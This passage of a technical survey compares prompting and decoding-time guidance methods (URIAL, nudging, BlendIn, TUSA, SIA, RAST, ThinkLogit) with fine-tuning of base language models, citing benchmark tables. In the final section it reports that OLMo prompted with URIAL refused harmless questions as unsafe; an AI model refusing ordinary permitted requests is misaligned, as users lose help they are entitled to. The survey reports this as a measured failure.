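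First-turn scores on MT-Bench rose as the number of examples grew to about 20, then levelled off. Using more than 30 had no clear benefit, and for Llama 3.1 8B the scores fell slightly after 100. The early gains contradict Lin and colleagues' finding that three examples were about as good as eight. The quality of the examples probably explains the difference. Three random SkillMix examples did as well as URIAL's hand-written ones for Mistral and better for Llama.

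By contrast, second-turn scores, which measure how well the model handles follow-up questions, fell as the prompt included more single-turn examples, eventually dropping below those of the base model alone.

The source of the examples mattered in earlier experiments too. Adding 37 well-rated examples from Evol-Instruct, an older dataset, raised Mistral's first-turn score from 6.99 to 7.33. Adding a varied selection from a third dataset, OpenHermes, made the model do worse than it did with URIAL alone, whatever the size of the selection. Strangely, adding the OpenHermes questions without their answers raised the score to about 7.5, as long as URIAL's three complete examples stayed in the prompt.

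### Searching for the best examples

Instead of adding examples at random, Zhao and colleagues also looked for the ones that worked best:

1. They drew 100 examples from SkillMix and added each in turn to URIAL as a fourth example.
2. The base model answered the MT-Bench questions with each of the 100 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo scored the answers.
3. They kept the best example, discarded candidates that had scored poorly, and repeated the search for a fifth and a sixth example.
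4. GPT-4, the benchmark's usual judge, scored the final prompts.

This greedy search takes the best choice at each step without going back. Adding one example raised the first-turn score of Llama 3.1 8B from 6.95 to 7.61, and adding three raised it to 7.81. For Mistral 7B v0.2, the first example raised the score from 7.00 to 7.52, and the next two lowered it slightly.

These numbers are optimistic because the search used the same questions as the final test. AlpacaEval 2.0 provides a check, and there the same prompts brought little improvement:

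| Setup | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no examples | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| URIAL | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| URIAL and three examples from the search | 8.6% | 8.2% |
| 3 random SkillMix examples | 12.5% | 11.6% |
| 10 random SkillMix examples | 14.9% | 15.1% |
| 50 random SkillMix examples | 13.8% | 15.5% |
| Official tuned model | 17.1% | 24.2% |

The tuned Mistral's score comes from the leaderboard figures that Kaur and colleagues cite, and the tuned Llama's from Lambert and colleagues.

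Random SkillMix examples did better than the carefully selected prompt, and ten of them brought Mistral within about two points of its tuned version. This is much more favourable to prompting than URIAL's 8 percent. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote the SkillMix answers, and AlpacaEval 2.0 compares every answer with one by GPT-4 Turbo. A base model that imitates that model's style may therefore do better here than it would on other benchmarks.

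A prompt that works for one model may not work for another. In the first version of the study, the team searched for examples with Mistral 7B v0.2 and then tried them on other base models. Mixtral's first-turn score was 8.28 before any were added, 8.36 with one, 7.79 with two and 8.58 with three. For a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, two examples raised the score from 5.19 to 5.57, but adding the third lowered it to 5.10.

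Restyling the examples led to similarly modest gains. Hua and colleagues' best prompt for MT-Bench, three longer and friendlier examples without a refusal, beat URIAL by 0.2 to 0.3 points on average. Mistral 7B v0.1's first-turn score fell, but its second-turn score rose from 5.44 to 6.22, even though none of the examples had a second turn. With these prompts, it was again the only one of their three base models to outscore its tuned version.

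### Prompting and tuning with the same examples

An official chat model was trained on far more than a few examples, so comparing it with a prompt is a poor test of which method makes better use of the same data. Zhao and colleagues therefore used each of several random sets of SkillMix examples both as a prompt and as training data for supervised fine-tuning. The prompts contained 3 to 250 examples, the most that fit into the context window, while the fine-tuning sets went up to 4,000.

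On the first turn, prompting and tuning were almost equal for Mistral 7B v0.2 up to 50 examples. After that, tuning continued to improve while prompting did not. For Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better between 3 and 30 examples. Tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best prompt, which used only 20 or 30.

It is surprising that tuning on three examples worked at all, since a model might just memorise so little data. This may partly be because Mistral already scores 6.61 with the right decoding settings, so light tuning needs to do little more than preserve that score.

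Prompting with a few good examples is therefore a real alternative to tuning for single questions. A developer with 20 examples can try them in a prompt within minutes and change them later.

The quality of the data affected both methods. With examples from Evol-Instruct, both did clearly worse than with SkillMix.

Tuning worked far better than prompting on the second turn. The tuned models improved with more examples, while the prompted models got worse. Tuned Mistral almost matched the official tuned version. Both methods used the same single-turn examples, so the tuned models must have generalised to multi-turn conversations, which they hadn't trained on.

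The layout of the prompt probably explains this. URIAL presents a list of queries and answers under identical headings, and each query begins a new topic. When the user asks the model to rewrite its previous answer, the request appears as one more item on the list. A base model that continues the pattern will tend to treat the request as a new question, and fifty examples make the pattern stronger than three do. After tuning, the context contains only the conversation, without the examples.

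The two methods also change the model's predictions differently. Zhao and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the base model's predictions and those of the prompted or tuned model at each token of 25 SkillMix answers. With URIAL, the divergence was considerable for the first few tokens and then fell to nearly zero. Tuned models differed from the base model throughout the answer, even when trained on only three examples.

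Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment*, found the same pattern with Llama 2 7B and built a method on it. The base model writes the first ten tokens with the examples in its prompt. The software then removes the examples, and the model finishes the answer without them. To preserve some of their influence, the software copies the model's internal values at the tokens that separate the question from the answer. In a test that forced every answer to 4,096 tokens, this was up to 5.45 times as fast as keeping the examples. The answers also scored slightly higher.

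If a prompt mainly determines how an answer begins, adding more examples will soon stop helping. Zhao and colleagues similarly suspect that a model can infer a style of response from the prompt, but that the signal is too weak for the model to benefit from many examples. However, as in the 2023 token comparison, the models in both measurements were continuing a ready-made answer, which makes later tokens easier to predict.

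### What counts as the tuned model

Whether a prompt matches tuning also depends on how good the tuning is. Kaur and colleagues tuned Mistral 7B v0.2 on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written examples. The tuned model won 8.6 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 and averaged 6.45 on MT-Bench, close to URIAL's 8.2 percent and 6.27. Tuning the same model on the 4,000 SkillMix examples raised the win rate to 36.7 percent, more than twice the official version's 17.1 percent, but its MT-Bench average was 7.16, below the official version's 7.64.

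A replication on the original benchmark supports the same point. Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, tested URIAL on just-eval-instruct with base models released after the original study. These are averages over the five aspects other than safety, from 1 to 5:

| Model | Base, no examples | URIAL | Tuned | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.62 | 34% |
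| EuroLLM 9B | 3.78 | 4.27 | 4.29 | 96% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.99 | 2.70 | 4.20 | 32% |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 1.68 | 2.96 | 3.28 | 80% |

The large gap for Llama 3.1 8B shows that URIAL's weakness with newer models isn't limited to MT-Bench. The prompt did much better with EuroLLM, a family of models for European languages. Ponce and Etchegoyhen point out that the Llama models had gone through preference training and the EuroLLM models hadn't, so the prompt was compared with a less thoroughly tuned model. But preference training can't be the whole explanation, because according to Kaur and colleagues, the tuned Mistral 7B v0.2 had only supervised fine-tuning and still beat URIAL by 1.37 points on MT-Bench.

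More examples helped here too, up to a point. With 12 examples instead of 3, Llama 3.1 8B's deficit in English shrank from 0.76 to 0.48, and EuroLLM 9B moved slightly ahead of its tuned version. With 24, both models did worse in Spanish than with 12. The best number of examples depended on the model, its size and the language.

Small models were less reliable with a prompt. With URIAL, 13.4 percent of Llama 3.2 1B's answers either ran to the 2,048-token limit or contained code that nobody had asked for. Without examples, the figure was 23.75 percent.

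The prompt was also less dependable outside English. With it, EuroLLM 9B nearly matched its tuned version in English but fell 0.36 points behind in Spanish and 0.32 in French. In Basque, a Llama model with extra pretraining in the language scored 3.99 with URIAL and 4.57 after tuning. An alternative to tuning would be most useful for languages like Basque, because they have much more ordinary text than instructions and answers to train on.

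### Abilities outside the test

Zhao and colleagues tested only instruction following, not safety. The first version of their paper listed other abilities that developers add in post-training, such as calling external software and resisting attempts to manipulate the model. They doubted that prompting could supply these, since it had trouble with ordinary conversation.

In *ContractBench* (2026), a model has to complete 33 tasks by calling tools. Ten base models, including versions of Qwen 3.5 and Ministral-3, scored zero on every task. They had no chat template and no format for requesting a tool, so they wrote ordinary text. A prompt with example calls might supply the format, so the zeros don't show how far in-context alignment could get.

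For base models from 2025 and 2026, researchers have used prompts like URIAL's as a tool more often than they have tested them against tuning. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), for instance, uses three examples to get stable answers from the base version of OLMo 3 7B, then compares those answers with ones from later stages of training. The researchers prepared the examples both with and without lists and bold type, because a base model copies the formatting too.

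## Guiding only some tokens, and carrying over reasoning

Proxy-tuning runs two small models beside the large one at every token, even though the large base model would have chosen most of those tokens anyway. In October 2024, Fei and colleagues proposed nudging, which uses a small tuned model only where the base model is uncertain. Other groups have since tried different rules for when to guide the base model, and some have also used small models to pass on long step-by-step reasoning.

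### How nudging works

Nudging depends on two properties of shifted tokens, which are tokens that a tuned model chooses but its base model doesn't rank in the top three. Fei and colleagues measured both properties on samples from GSM8K, MMLU and just-eval-instruct.

Base models tend to be unsure at the positions where a tuned model would choose a different token. On GSM8K, when Llama 2 70B's most likely token had a probability below 10 percent, the chat model's most likely token was different more than 90 percent of the time. Flagging every position where that probability was below 50 percent caught over 80 percent of the positions where the two models differed, while flagging only 11 percent of all positions. A program can therefore find most of these positions without the large tuned model.

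The small tuned model must also choose much the same tokens there as a large tuned model would. On GSM8K, the large tuned model's choice was among the small one's top three at 83 percent of shifted positions for Llama 2 and 88 percent for Gemma 2, but at only 38 percent for OLMo. Nudging uses only the small model's first choice, so these figures overstate how often it would pick the large model's token.

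The method writes an answer in four steps:

1. The base model writes one token after another, as long as the probability of its top choice stays at or above a threshold (0.3 or 0.4 in the main tests).
2. When the probability falls below the threshold, the program passes the question and the answer so far to the guide model, which writes up to 16 tokens.
3. If the guide model ends the answer within those tokens, the program adds all of them and stops. Otherwise it keeps only the first word.
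4. The base model continues from there.

The program takes a whole word rather than a single token because, when the guide model contributed only "Sure", Llama 2 tended to complete it to "Surely", which usually led to a worse answer. Exchanging words also lets models with different vocabularies work together. The guide model can end the answer, so the base model doesn't have to produce the end marker.

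In one test problem, Doxa eats one slice of apple, her sister eats one more than Doxa, and her brother eats one more than the sister. Llama 2 70B alone answers 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and then repeats the question. When guided by the 7-billion-parameter chat model, it first says it will solve the problem step by step, then gets 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

### Results on eleven benchmarks

Fei and colleagues used eleven benchmarks with known answers: three sets of maths word problems, five of commonsense questions, two of symbolic puzzles, and MMLU. The prompt asked the models to walk through their reasoning and contained no examples. These are the average scores in percent:

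| Models (large, guide) | Large base | Guide alone | Nudging | Large tuned | Gap closed from base | Gap closed from guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B, 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 | 105% | 108% |
| Gemma 2 (27B, 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 | 93% | 78% |
| OLMo (7B, 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 | 116% | 120% |

Proxy-tuning's results with Llama 2 looked much weaker when compared with the small tuned model alone, but Nudging's results hold up in that comparison. In these tests, it was clearly worth running the large base model as well as the guide.

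Nudging's small leads over the tuned models are less secure, because each depends on a single benchmark. In Coin Flip, the model has to say whether a coin is still heads up after several people have either flipped it or left it alone. The large tuned models tended to answer that the chance was 50 percent, and scored 38.3 percent (Llama 2) and 11.3 percent (Gemma 2). Nudging scored 57.4 and 42.7 percent, but random yes-or-no guessing would score about 50 percent. Without Coin Flip, Llama 2 70B Chat averages 58.6 and nudging 57.9, and nudging's deficit with Gemma 2 grows from 4 points to almost 8. Nudging's lead with OLMo comes from MultiArith, a set of short arithmetic problems, where nudging scored 71.1 percent and the tuned model 32.8. Without MultiArith, the tuned OLMo is ahead by 2 points.

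The most striking result is on a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several words, joined together. Given a plain instruction, the base model, Gemma 2 27B, solved 6.7 percent of these puzzles alone, and its 2-billion-parameter guide solved 4.7 percent. Together they solved 86 percent, more than the large tuned model's 82 percent. The base model could evidently do the task once the guide had set up the answer.

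The researchers chose the threshold that worked best for each model family. This probably inflated the results only slightly, because scores were fairly steady for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5.

### Comparison with proxy-tuning, and running costs

On 200 questions from each benchmark, nudging averaged 58.0 percent to proxy-tuning's 53.2 with Llama 2, 70.9 to 61.2 with Gemma 2, and 42.0 to 36.3 with OLMo.

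However, Fei and colleagues ran a restricted form of proxy-tuning. Their interface returned only each model's 100 most probable tokens, so they could combine scores only for tokens on all three models' lists. With Gemma 2, about half of nudging's lead comes from the letter puzzle alone, where nudging solved 86 percent of the puzzles and proxy-tuning solved 25 percent. Proxy-tuning with Gemma 2 was ahead by 2 to 5 points on the three maths sets.

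The speed comparison depends even more on the setup. Nudging took 286 seconds for 100 GSM8K problems and proxy-tuning took 5,330, almost 19 times as long. But the server reprocessed the whole text for every request, and proxy-tuning needed a request to each of its three models for every token. In the original proxy-tuning experiments, which ran the models locally, proxy-tuning took only 1.5 times as long as a 70-billion-parameter chat model.

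Sending requests in blocks also wastes work. The base model writes L tokens per request, and the program discards everything after the first uncertain one. If the guide model supplies a share R of the final answer, the discarded share of the base model's tokens is at most

L / (1/R + L − 1)

With L = 16 and R = 15.7 percent, the figure for Llama 2 on just-eval-instruct, at most 74.9 percent of the base model's tokens can be discarded. The measured share was 73.3 percent, so the base model generated almost four tokens for each one the program kept.

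A second version of the software avoids this by storing both models' intermediate results. With it, Llama 2 70B and its guide ran at 87 percent of the speed of the base model alone.

### Guides from other families

Nudging passes words between models, so an old guide model can work with a new base model. Gemma 2 27B, guided by Llama 2 7B Chat, scored 65.3 percent on GSM8K and 67.0 percent on MMLU. Llama 2 70B Chat, the best of the older family's tuned models, scored 48.5 and 57.4 percent.

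The newer family could reach that target easily. The tuned 2-billion-parameter Gemma scored 63.8 percent on GSM8K and 57.5 percent on MMLU by itself. As a guide for Gemma 2 27B, it raised the scores to 74.6 and 66.8 percent. With the Llama guide instead, the GSM8K score was about nine points lower, and the MMLU score was no lower. With a weaker guide, the tuned OLMo 7B, the GSM8K score was much lower, at 43.3 percent, but the MMLU score was still 64.4 percent.

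Within the Gemma 2 family, a larger guide model hardly improved the results, while a larger base model improved them a lot. Fei and colleagues take this as further evidence that core abilities come from pretraining.

Their results for Llama 3 point the other way. Guided by the tuned 8-billion-parameter model, the 70-billion-parameter base model scored 68.5 percent on GSM8K, a maths benchmark. This was worse than the guide alone, which scored 73.3 percent, and the tuned 70-billion-parameter model, which scored 82.8 percent. On MMLU, the combination beat the guide by only 1.3 points.

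Fei and colleagues attribute this to Meta's newer post-training, which aimed to strengthen maths, coding and reasoning. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the tuned 8-billion-parameter model scores 51.9 percent without examples, while the 70-billion-parameter base model scores 41.4 percent with them. When the small tuned model is better at the task, it is a mistake to let the base model write most of the answer. URIAL also fell behind with Llama 3, most clearly in maths and coding.

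### When guidance makes answers worse

Nudging assumes that the guide model predicts better tokens wherever the base model is unsure. In *To Intervene or Not*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) tested this assumption with newer models. They used small tuned models from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families as guides for three base models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They ran all nine models, including the tuned versions of the base models for comparison, on six benchmarks.

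Guidance often made answers worse than the base model's own. Qwen3 1.7B failed as a guide for Qwen3 8B on all six benchmarks, even though both are from the same family. Its results with other families were mixed. The Llama and Gemma guides worked about as well outside their families as within them. Differences in vocabulary didn't explain the pattern, since how often the guide model's word was among the base model's top 50 candidates did not correlate significantly with the results.

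The share of tokens from the guide model was more informative. On three of the benchmarks, including GSM8K, results tended to be significantly worse when this share was higher, and they were generally poor above about 20 percent. Gan and colleagues think errors compound because an unsuitable word from the guide model leads the base model into text that is hard for it to continue, which lowers its confidence and makes the program call the guide model again. In their illustration, a guide that writes a plus sign instead of a minus sign supplies 28 percent of the tokens in a wrong answer, while a reliable guide supplies 12 percent of those in a correct one.

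Capping the guide model's share of tokens at 15 percent lowered accuracy on GSM8K for all four pairs the researchers tried, in one case from 54 to 46 percent. Heavy reliance on the guide is therefore better understood as a symptom of a poor match. The 20 percent mark is a rough warning sign, since each benchmark had only nine pairs of models, but it is useful because a developer can measure the share on a hundred questions in a few minutes. Fei and colleagues measured shares between 5.5 and 17.9 percent on just-eval-instruct.

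### Blending the two predictions

Gan and colleagues' remedy, BlendIn, replaces the choice between two models with a weighted average. Where the base model's top probability is below 0.4, the program computes

P(w) = α × P_guide(w) + (1 − α) × P_base(w)

for every candidate token w and picks the highest. The weight α depends on how confident the two models are:

α = g / (b + g) + 0.1 × P_base(t)

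Here b and g are the base and guide models' top probabilities, and t is the guide model's most probable token. The second term gives the guide slightly more weight if t is also likely under the base model. The program keeps α between 0 and 1.

Suppose the base model gives token A 35 percent and token B 5 percent, while the guide model gives B 40 percent and A 30 percent. Nudging would choose B. In the blend, α is about 0.54, which gives A 32 percent and B 24 percent, so A ranks first. If the guide model gave B 90 percent and A 5 percent, α would rise to about 0.73 and B would rank first by a wide margin. The formula filters out the guide's low-confidence suggestions but offers little protection when the guide gives a wrong token high probability.

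These are the results for 100 GSM8K problems, in percent:

| Guide and base model | Base alone | Nudging | BlendIn | Tuned version of base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen guiding Llama | 11 | 27 | 31 | 87 |
| Qwen guiding Gemma | 32 | 54 | 56 | 86 |
| Gemma guiding Llama | 11 | 59 | 60 | 87 |
| Llama guiding Gemma | 32 | 67 | 67 | 86 |

The paper reports improvements of up to 50 percent, the largest being a rise from 10 to 15 correct answers out of 100 on a safety test. On the full test sets, BlendIn and nudging had identical GSM8K scores for all three model pairs tested, and their scores elsewhere differed by at most two points, which was within the margin of error. The reported numbers are also inconsistent. For Qwen guiding Llama on the full GSM8K set, BlendIn's score is 29 percent in the main table but 12 percent in an appendix, with the same default settings.

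The diagnosis is therefore better supported than the remedy. Every guided pair in the table scored at least 19 points below the tuned version of its base model, whereas Fei and colleagues found near-parity with Llama 2.

### Listening to the guide only when it is confident

*Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reverses nudging's rule by looking at the guide model's confidence instead of the large model's. Its guide has only 4 million parameters and accepts or rejects the tokens that the large model proposes, without writing any text itself. An earlier system consulted this guide at every token, but Zhu and colleagues found that most of the guide's decisions were close to a coin toss.

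Their method, TUSA, multiplies two quantities for each proposed token:

score = confidence × informativeness

Confidence is the KL divergence between the guide model's decision and an even split. With two options, this equals ln 2 minus the decision's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty. A guide that is 90 percent sure has a confidence of 0.37, and one that is 55 percent sure has only 0.005. Informativeness is low for words that occur in most documents, such as "the", and high for rare ones. The guide model decides only if the score reaches a threshold, which changes with the average score of the preceding tokens. If the guide model rejects a token, the program tries the next most probable one.

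TUSA, Zhu and colleagues' method, skipped about half of the guide's decisions. Against the version that consulted the guide at every token, its wins exceeded its losses by an average of 4.9 percent of all comparisons on AlpacaEval and 5.6 percent on just-eval-instruct. On three safety benchmarks, it also beat a version that applied guidance equally often but at random positions, so the choice of positions mattered. TUSA wasn't faster, because the large model accounts for most of the running time.

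The comparisons covered five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, but did not include the developers' own chat versions. They are evidence for guiding only some tokens, but provide little evidence of how close the result comes to ordinary tuning.

### Steering with a trained value model

In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (February 2026), Hu, Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen3 base models matched or surpassed their instruct versions on most benchmarks with only 20 to 40 percent of tokens steered.

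The method, SIA, uses a value model, which reads a partly written answer and predicts how highly a reward model would score it. At each position, the program first computes the entropy of the base model's prediction:

E = −Σ p(v) × log p(v)

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. If E is below a threshold, usually around 1, the base model continues unaided. Otherwise the program takes its ten most probable tokens and adjusts their probabilities:

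new probability of v ∝ p(v) × exp(β × value of the answer so far with v added)

The strength β was 1. Hu and colleagues also tried steering at random positions, at the beginning of the answer, and where the model's attention pattern changed. Choosing positions by entropy worked best overall. Steering the first tokens did fairly well on harmful requests but poorly on ordinary ones, where more of the important choices come later.

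SIA leaves the base model's weights alone but still requires training. In the standard setup, the researchers trained a value model as large as the base model, using about 117,000 responses scored by an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They updated only a small set of added weights, which took a few hours on one H200 graphics processor. This requires much less compute than full post-training, but a developer who can do it could also tune the base model in the same way. For larger base models, they used smaller value models, such as one with 4 billion parameters for Qwen3 14B.

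Scoring ten candidates at every token with a value model the same size as the base model also adds about ten times the base model's own computation at inference. Steering only a fifth of the tokens would cut the added computation to about twice the base model's.

The scoring method weakens the claim of parity. The judge was a version of the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 built on Llama 3.1 8B, and the value model had learned from a version built on Qwen3 8B. Hu and colleagues call the judge independent, but two models from one series are likely to share preferences. SIA therefore steered answers towards something close to the test score, while the instruct versions had been trained for other goals. Hu and colleagues used a reward score even for TruthfulQA, which is meant to measure whether answers are true.

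All answers also stopped at 256 tokens, which can cut off a model that writes long answers. In a further check with GPT-4o as judge, the steering and search methods ranked in a similar order, but this doesn't show that they match the instruct versions.

Results differed between model families. On an AlpacaEval sample, the base version of Qwen3 1.7B had an average reward of 1.8 before any steering, while Llama 3.2 1B had −18.0. Steering every token raised these to 5.5 and −8.5. Llama base models caught up with their instruct versions on harmful requests but remained less helpful and honest, partly because their text was less fluent.

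The high starting score shows that the Qwen3 base model already behaves much like an assistant. This may also be why the small Qwen guide did so badly in Gan and colleagues' tests, since a weak guide has little room to improve a base model that already answers well and more room to make it worse.

### Carrying reasoning from small models to large ones

A small model can also supply reasoning habits, such as checking a result or trying a second approach. *RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, June 2025) applied the proxy-tuning formula, at its usual strength of 1, to Qwen2.5 models trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems with checkable answers. The trained models came from SimpleRL, the restrictive recipe that changed few tokens in the Alibaba experiments. It changed few here too. Across 50 solutions written by the trained 32-billion-parameter model, its base version would have chosen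 the same next token about 95 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues reasoned that a change this small might be similar in models of different sizes.

These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter base model, in percent of problems solved. The tests range from school problems (GSM8K) to competition and olympiad mathematics. Minerva consists of university-level science and maths questions:

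| Benchmark | 32B base | With 1.5B pair | With 7B pair | With 14B pair | 32B trained | Gap closed by 14B pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 68.6 | 73.7 | 79.0 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 95% |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 12.5 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 27.6 | 62% |
| AMC 2023 | 52.5 | 54.7 | 58.4 | 65.2 | 69.6 | 74% |
| Minerva | 21.0 | 25.1 | 32.0 | 34.2 | 33.6 | 105% |
| OlympiadBench | 33.1 | 36.7 | 41.7 | 43.5 | 44.9 | 88% |
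| GSM8K | 93.1 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 95.3 | 95.7 | 85% |

With the 14-billion-parameter pair, RAST closed 84.8 percent of the gap on average. The base model's score may be slightly off, because it comes from one greedily decoded answer per problem, while the other scores are averages over 32 sampled answers.

The small trained model is again the stricter baseline. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the trained 14-billion-parameter model scores 53.5 percent alone, RAST scores 56.2 and the trained 32-billion-parameter model scores 58.8, so RAST closes about half of the gap between the two trained models. With the 7-billion-parameter pair, RAST averages 53.7 percent. Anyone who can download the trained 14-billion-parameter model would get practically the same accuracy from it without running three models at once.

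RAST is more attractive when no such model exists. Ouyang and colleagues estimate that training a smaller model and transferring the change can halve the GPU memory needed. They transferred reasoning from Llama 3.1 8B to the 70-billion-parameter base model. This raised its GSM8K score from 56.1 to 82.2 percent, but its AIME score only from 0 to 2.8 percent. On three programming benchmarks, transfer from a 7-billion-parameter coding model raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's average from 62.1 to 66.5 percent.

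RAST equalled or beat the directly trained model on all six maths benchmarks when a problem counted as solved if any of several sampled answers was right. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike, but combining three models seems to preserve more variety. That variety helps if a program can check the answers and pick a correct one.

### Long reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter guide

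ThinkLogit is meant to make a bigger change with a much smaller guide. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) wanted the base version of Qwen2.5 32B to produce the long chains of thought typical of reasoning models. Their formula is the same as RAST's, with a strength of 1. The guide was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a maths model that DeepSeek had tuned on 800,000 examples produced with its large reasoning model, R1.

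The table compares the result with two directly tuned versions of Qwen2.5 32B. One, s1.1, learned from 1,000 long solutions and the other, R1-Distill, from 800,000. GPQA contains science questions at doctoral level, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. Scores are percentages, averaged over eight attempts:

| Benchmark | 32B base | 1.5B guide | ThinkLogit | s1.1 32B | R1-Distill 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
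| AIME 2024 | 14.6 | 16.2 | 22.5 | 32.9 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 18.8 | 19.2 | 25.4 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 57.2 | 51.2 | 62.2 | 70.0 | 76.9 |
| MATH, hardest level | 44.7 | 47.5 | 55.3 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.9 | 28.9 | 41.8 | 51.9 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 48.3 | 36.2 | 54.1 | 58.0 | 75.4 |
| Average | 35.0 | 33.1 | 42.5 | 51.7 | 60.2 |

ThinkLogit beat both of its components on every benchmark, though on AIME 2025 it was barely ahead of the guide. It closed 45 percent of the gap to s1.1 and 30 percent of the gap to R1-Distill. This is much less than RAST's 84.8 percent, but the size of the guide probably explains much of the difference. RAST also closed only about 30 percent of the gap between average scores when it used its own 1.5-billion-parameter pair.

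In one example, the task is to find the value of a polynomial at 5. The guide model answers 100 and the base model 55. The combination starts writing a Python program, drops it as unworkable, switches to algebra, flags a fraction as doubtful and reaches the correct answer, 15.

Simpler ways of getting longer reasoning did worse. Replacing the end marker with "Wait" made the tuned version of Qwen2.5 32B write about 8,000 tokens per problem, but it mostly repeated its conclusion, and its accuracy was below that of the base model. Putting one long worked solution in the prompt also lengthened the answers and lowered accuracy. This result gives no evidence that a prompt can replace the small guide here, though a single example is a weak test of prompting.

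### Repetition and other limits

In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues report that applying the guidance from the first token often made the output repetitive. They solved this by letting the base model write the first 100 tokens alone. On AMC 2023, this raised accuracy from 50.9 to 62.2 percent and shortened the average answer from 6,442 to 4,343 tokens. The unguided model scored 57.2 percent, so guidance without the delay lowered accuracy.

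The delay probably does little harm, because words such as "wait" and "alternatively" matter throughout a long solution and a hundred tokens are a small part of it.

The strength of the guidance also mattered. On AMC 2023, accuracy dropped to 36.6 percent at a strength of 0.5 and 41.9 percent at 1.5, both well below the unguided model. RAST was less sensitive to strength and gave reasonable results on MATH500 between 0.3 and 1.5. The smaller changes from SimpleRL may be easier to add to another model than the very different style of a long-reasoning model.

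Further training of the guide raised the average modestly, from 42.5 to 43.5 percent. The researchers collected 10,000 pairs of answers, one from the guide and one from the large model, in which only one was correct, and trained the guide to prefer the correct one. Maths and science scores improved, but programming fell from 54.1 to 52.4, probably because all the pairs came from maths problems.

Some of the skill that guides gained from reinforcement learning also carried over to the models they guided. A guide trained on a single problem raised Qwen2.5 32B's scores on both AIME tests by 2.9 points. Another guide raised the scores of R1-Distill 32B, already a reasoning model, by 1.7 and 2.9 points. Each AIME has 30 problems, so with eight attempts per problem, a gain of 2.9 points means seven more correct answers out of 240.

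To guide models from other families, Zhang and colleagues matched each token to the one with the most similar spelling in the other model's vocabulary. The Qwen guide improved three large models from Meta, the Allen Institute for AI and LG on MATH500, one of them by 25.9 points. All three were instruct models, so the experiment added long reasoning to existing assistants and didn't test whether a guide could turn a base model from another family into an assistant.

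The two extra models slowed generation from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second when all three ran one after another. The longer answers add much more to the running time. On AIME 2025, the average length rose from 1,103 to 5,977 tokens, so at those speeds an answer would take about 13 minutes instead of two. A directly tuned reasoning model also writes long solutions, but it runs alone and generated 9.1 tokens per second.

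## What scores for response quality leave out

Two methods can get the same marks for quality while one gives far fewer correct answers. Fei and colleagues found this when they compared nudging with URIAL, the three-example prompt, on the same base models. GPT-4o graded answers to the ordinary requests in just-eval-instruct from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as clarity and depth. The researchers also measured the percentage of correct answers on eleven benchmarks with known solutions. These are the averages:

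| Base model | Quality, URIAL | Quality, nudging | Correct, URIAL | Correct, nudging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 4.39 | 4.24 | 46.6% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.45 | 4.41 | 59.8% | 70.3% |
| OLMo 7B | 3.25 | 3.28 | 16.2% | 40.8% |

The paper's summary gives 47.6 percent for URIAL with Llama 2, but the scores on the individual benchmarks average 46.6.

URIAL's quality scores are slightly higher than nudging's with two of the three models, but nudging gives 10 to 25 percentage points more correct answers with all three. The mismatch is greatest for OLMo, where the two methods get similar quality scores. With URIAL in its prompt, OLMo refused harmless questions as unsafe. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, fell from 71 percent without examples to 3.1 percent with URIAL.

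### Where the prompt loses correct answers

These are the Llama 2 results for each benchmark, in percent, with the plain base model and the official chat model for comparison:

| Benchmark | Base | URIAL | Nudging | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 10.0 | 47.3 | 46.2 | 48.5 |
| SVAMP (maths) | 11.7 | 59.7 | 63.3 | 64.0 |
| MultiArith (maths) | 4.4 | 56.7 | 71.1 | 63.9 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 26.6 | 63.9 | 57.4 | 57.4 |
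| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 78.3 | 81.2 | 75.9 | 77.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 42.2 | 52.6 | 59.2 | 70.3 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 62.7 | 45.0 | 60.0 | 58.9 |
| Date Understanding | 44.7 | 48.2 | 47.7 | 48.8 |
| Sports Understanding (yes or no) | 42.1 | 39.7 | 59.5 | 64.9 |
| Coin Flip (yes or no) | 47.7 | 9.2 | 57.4 | 38.3 |
| Last letters of words | 1.3 | 8.7 | 38.7 | 31.3 |

On average, URIAL closed 56 percent of the gap between the base model and the chat model. With Gemma 2 it closed 76 percent, and with OLMo it did worse than the plain base model.

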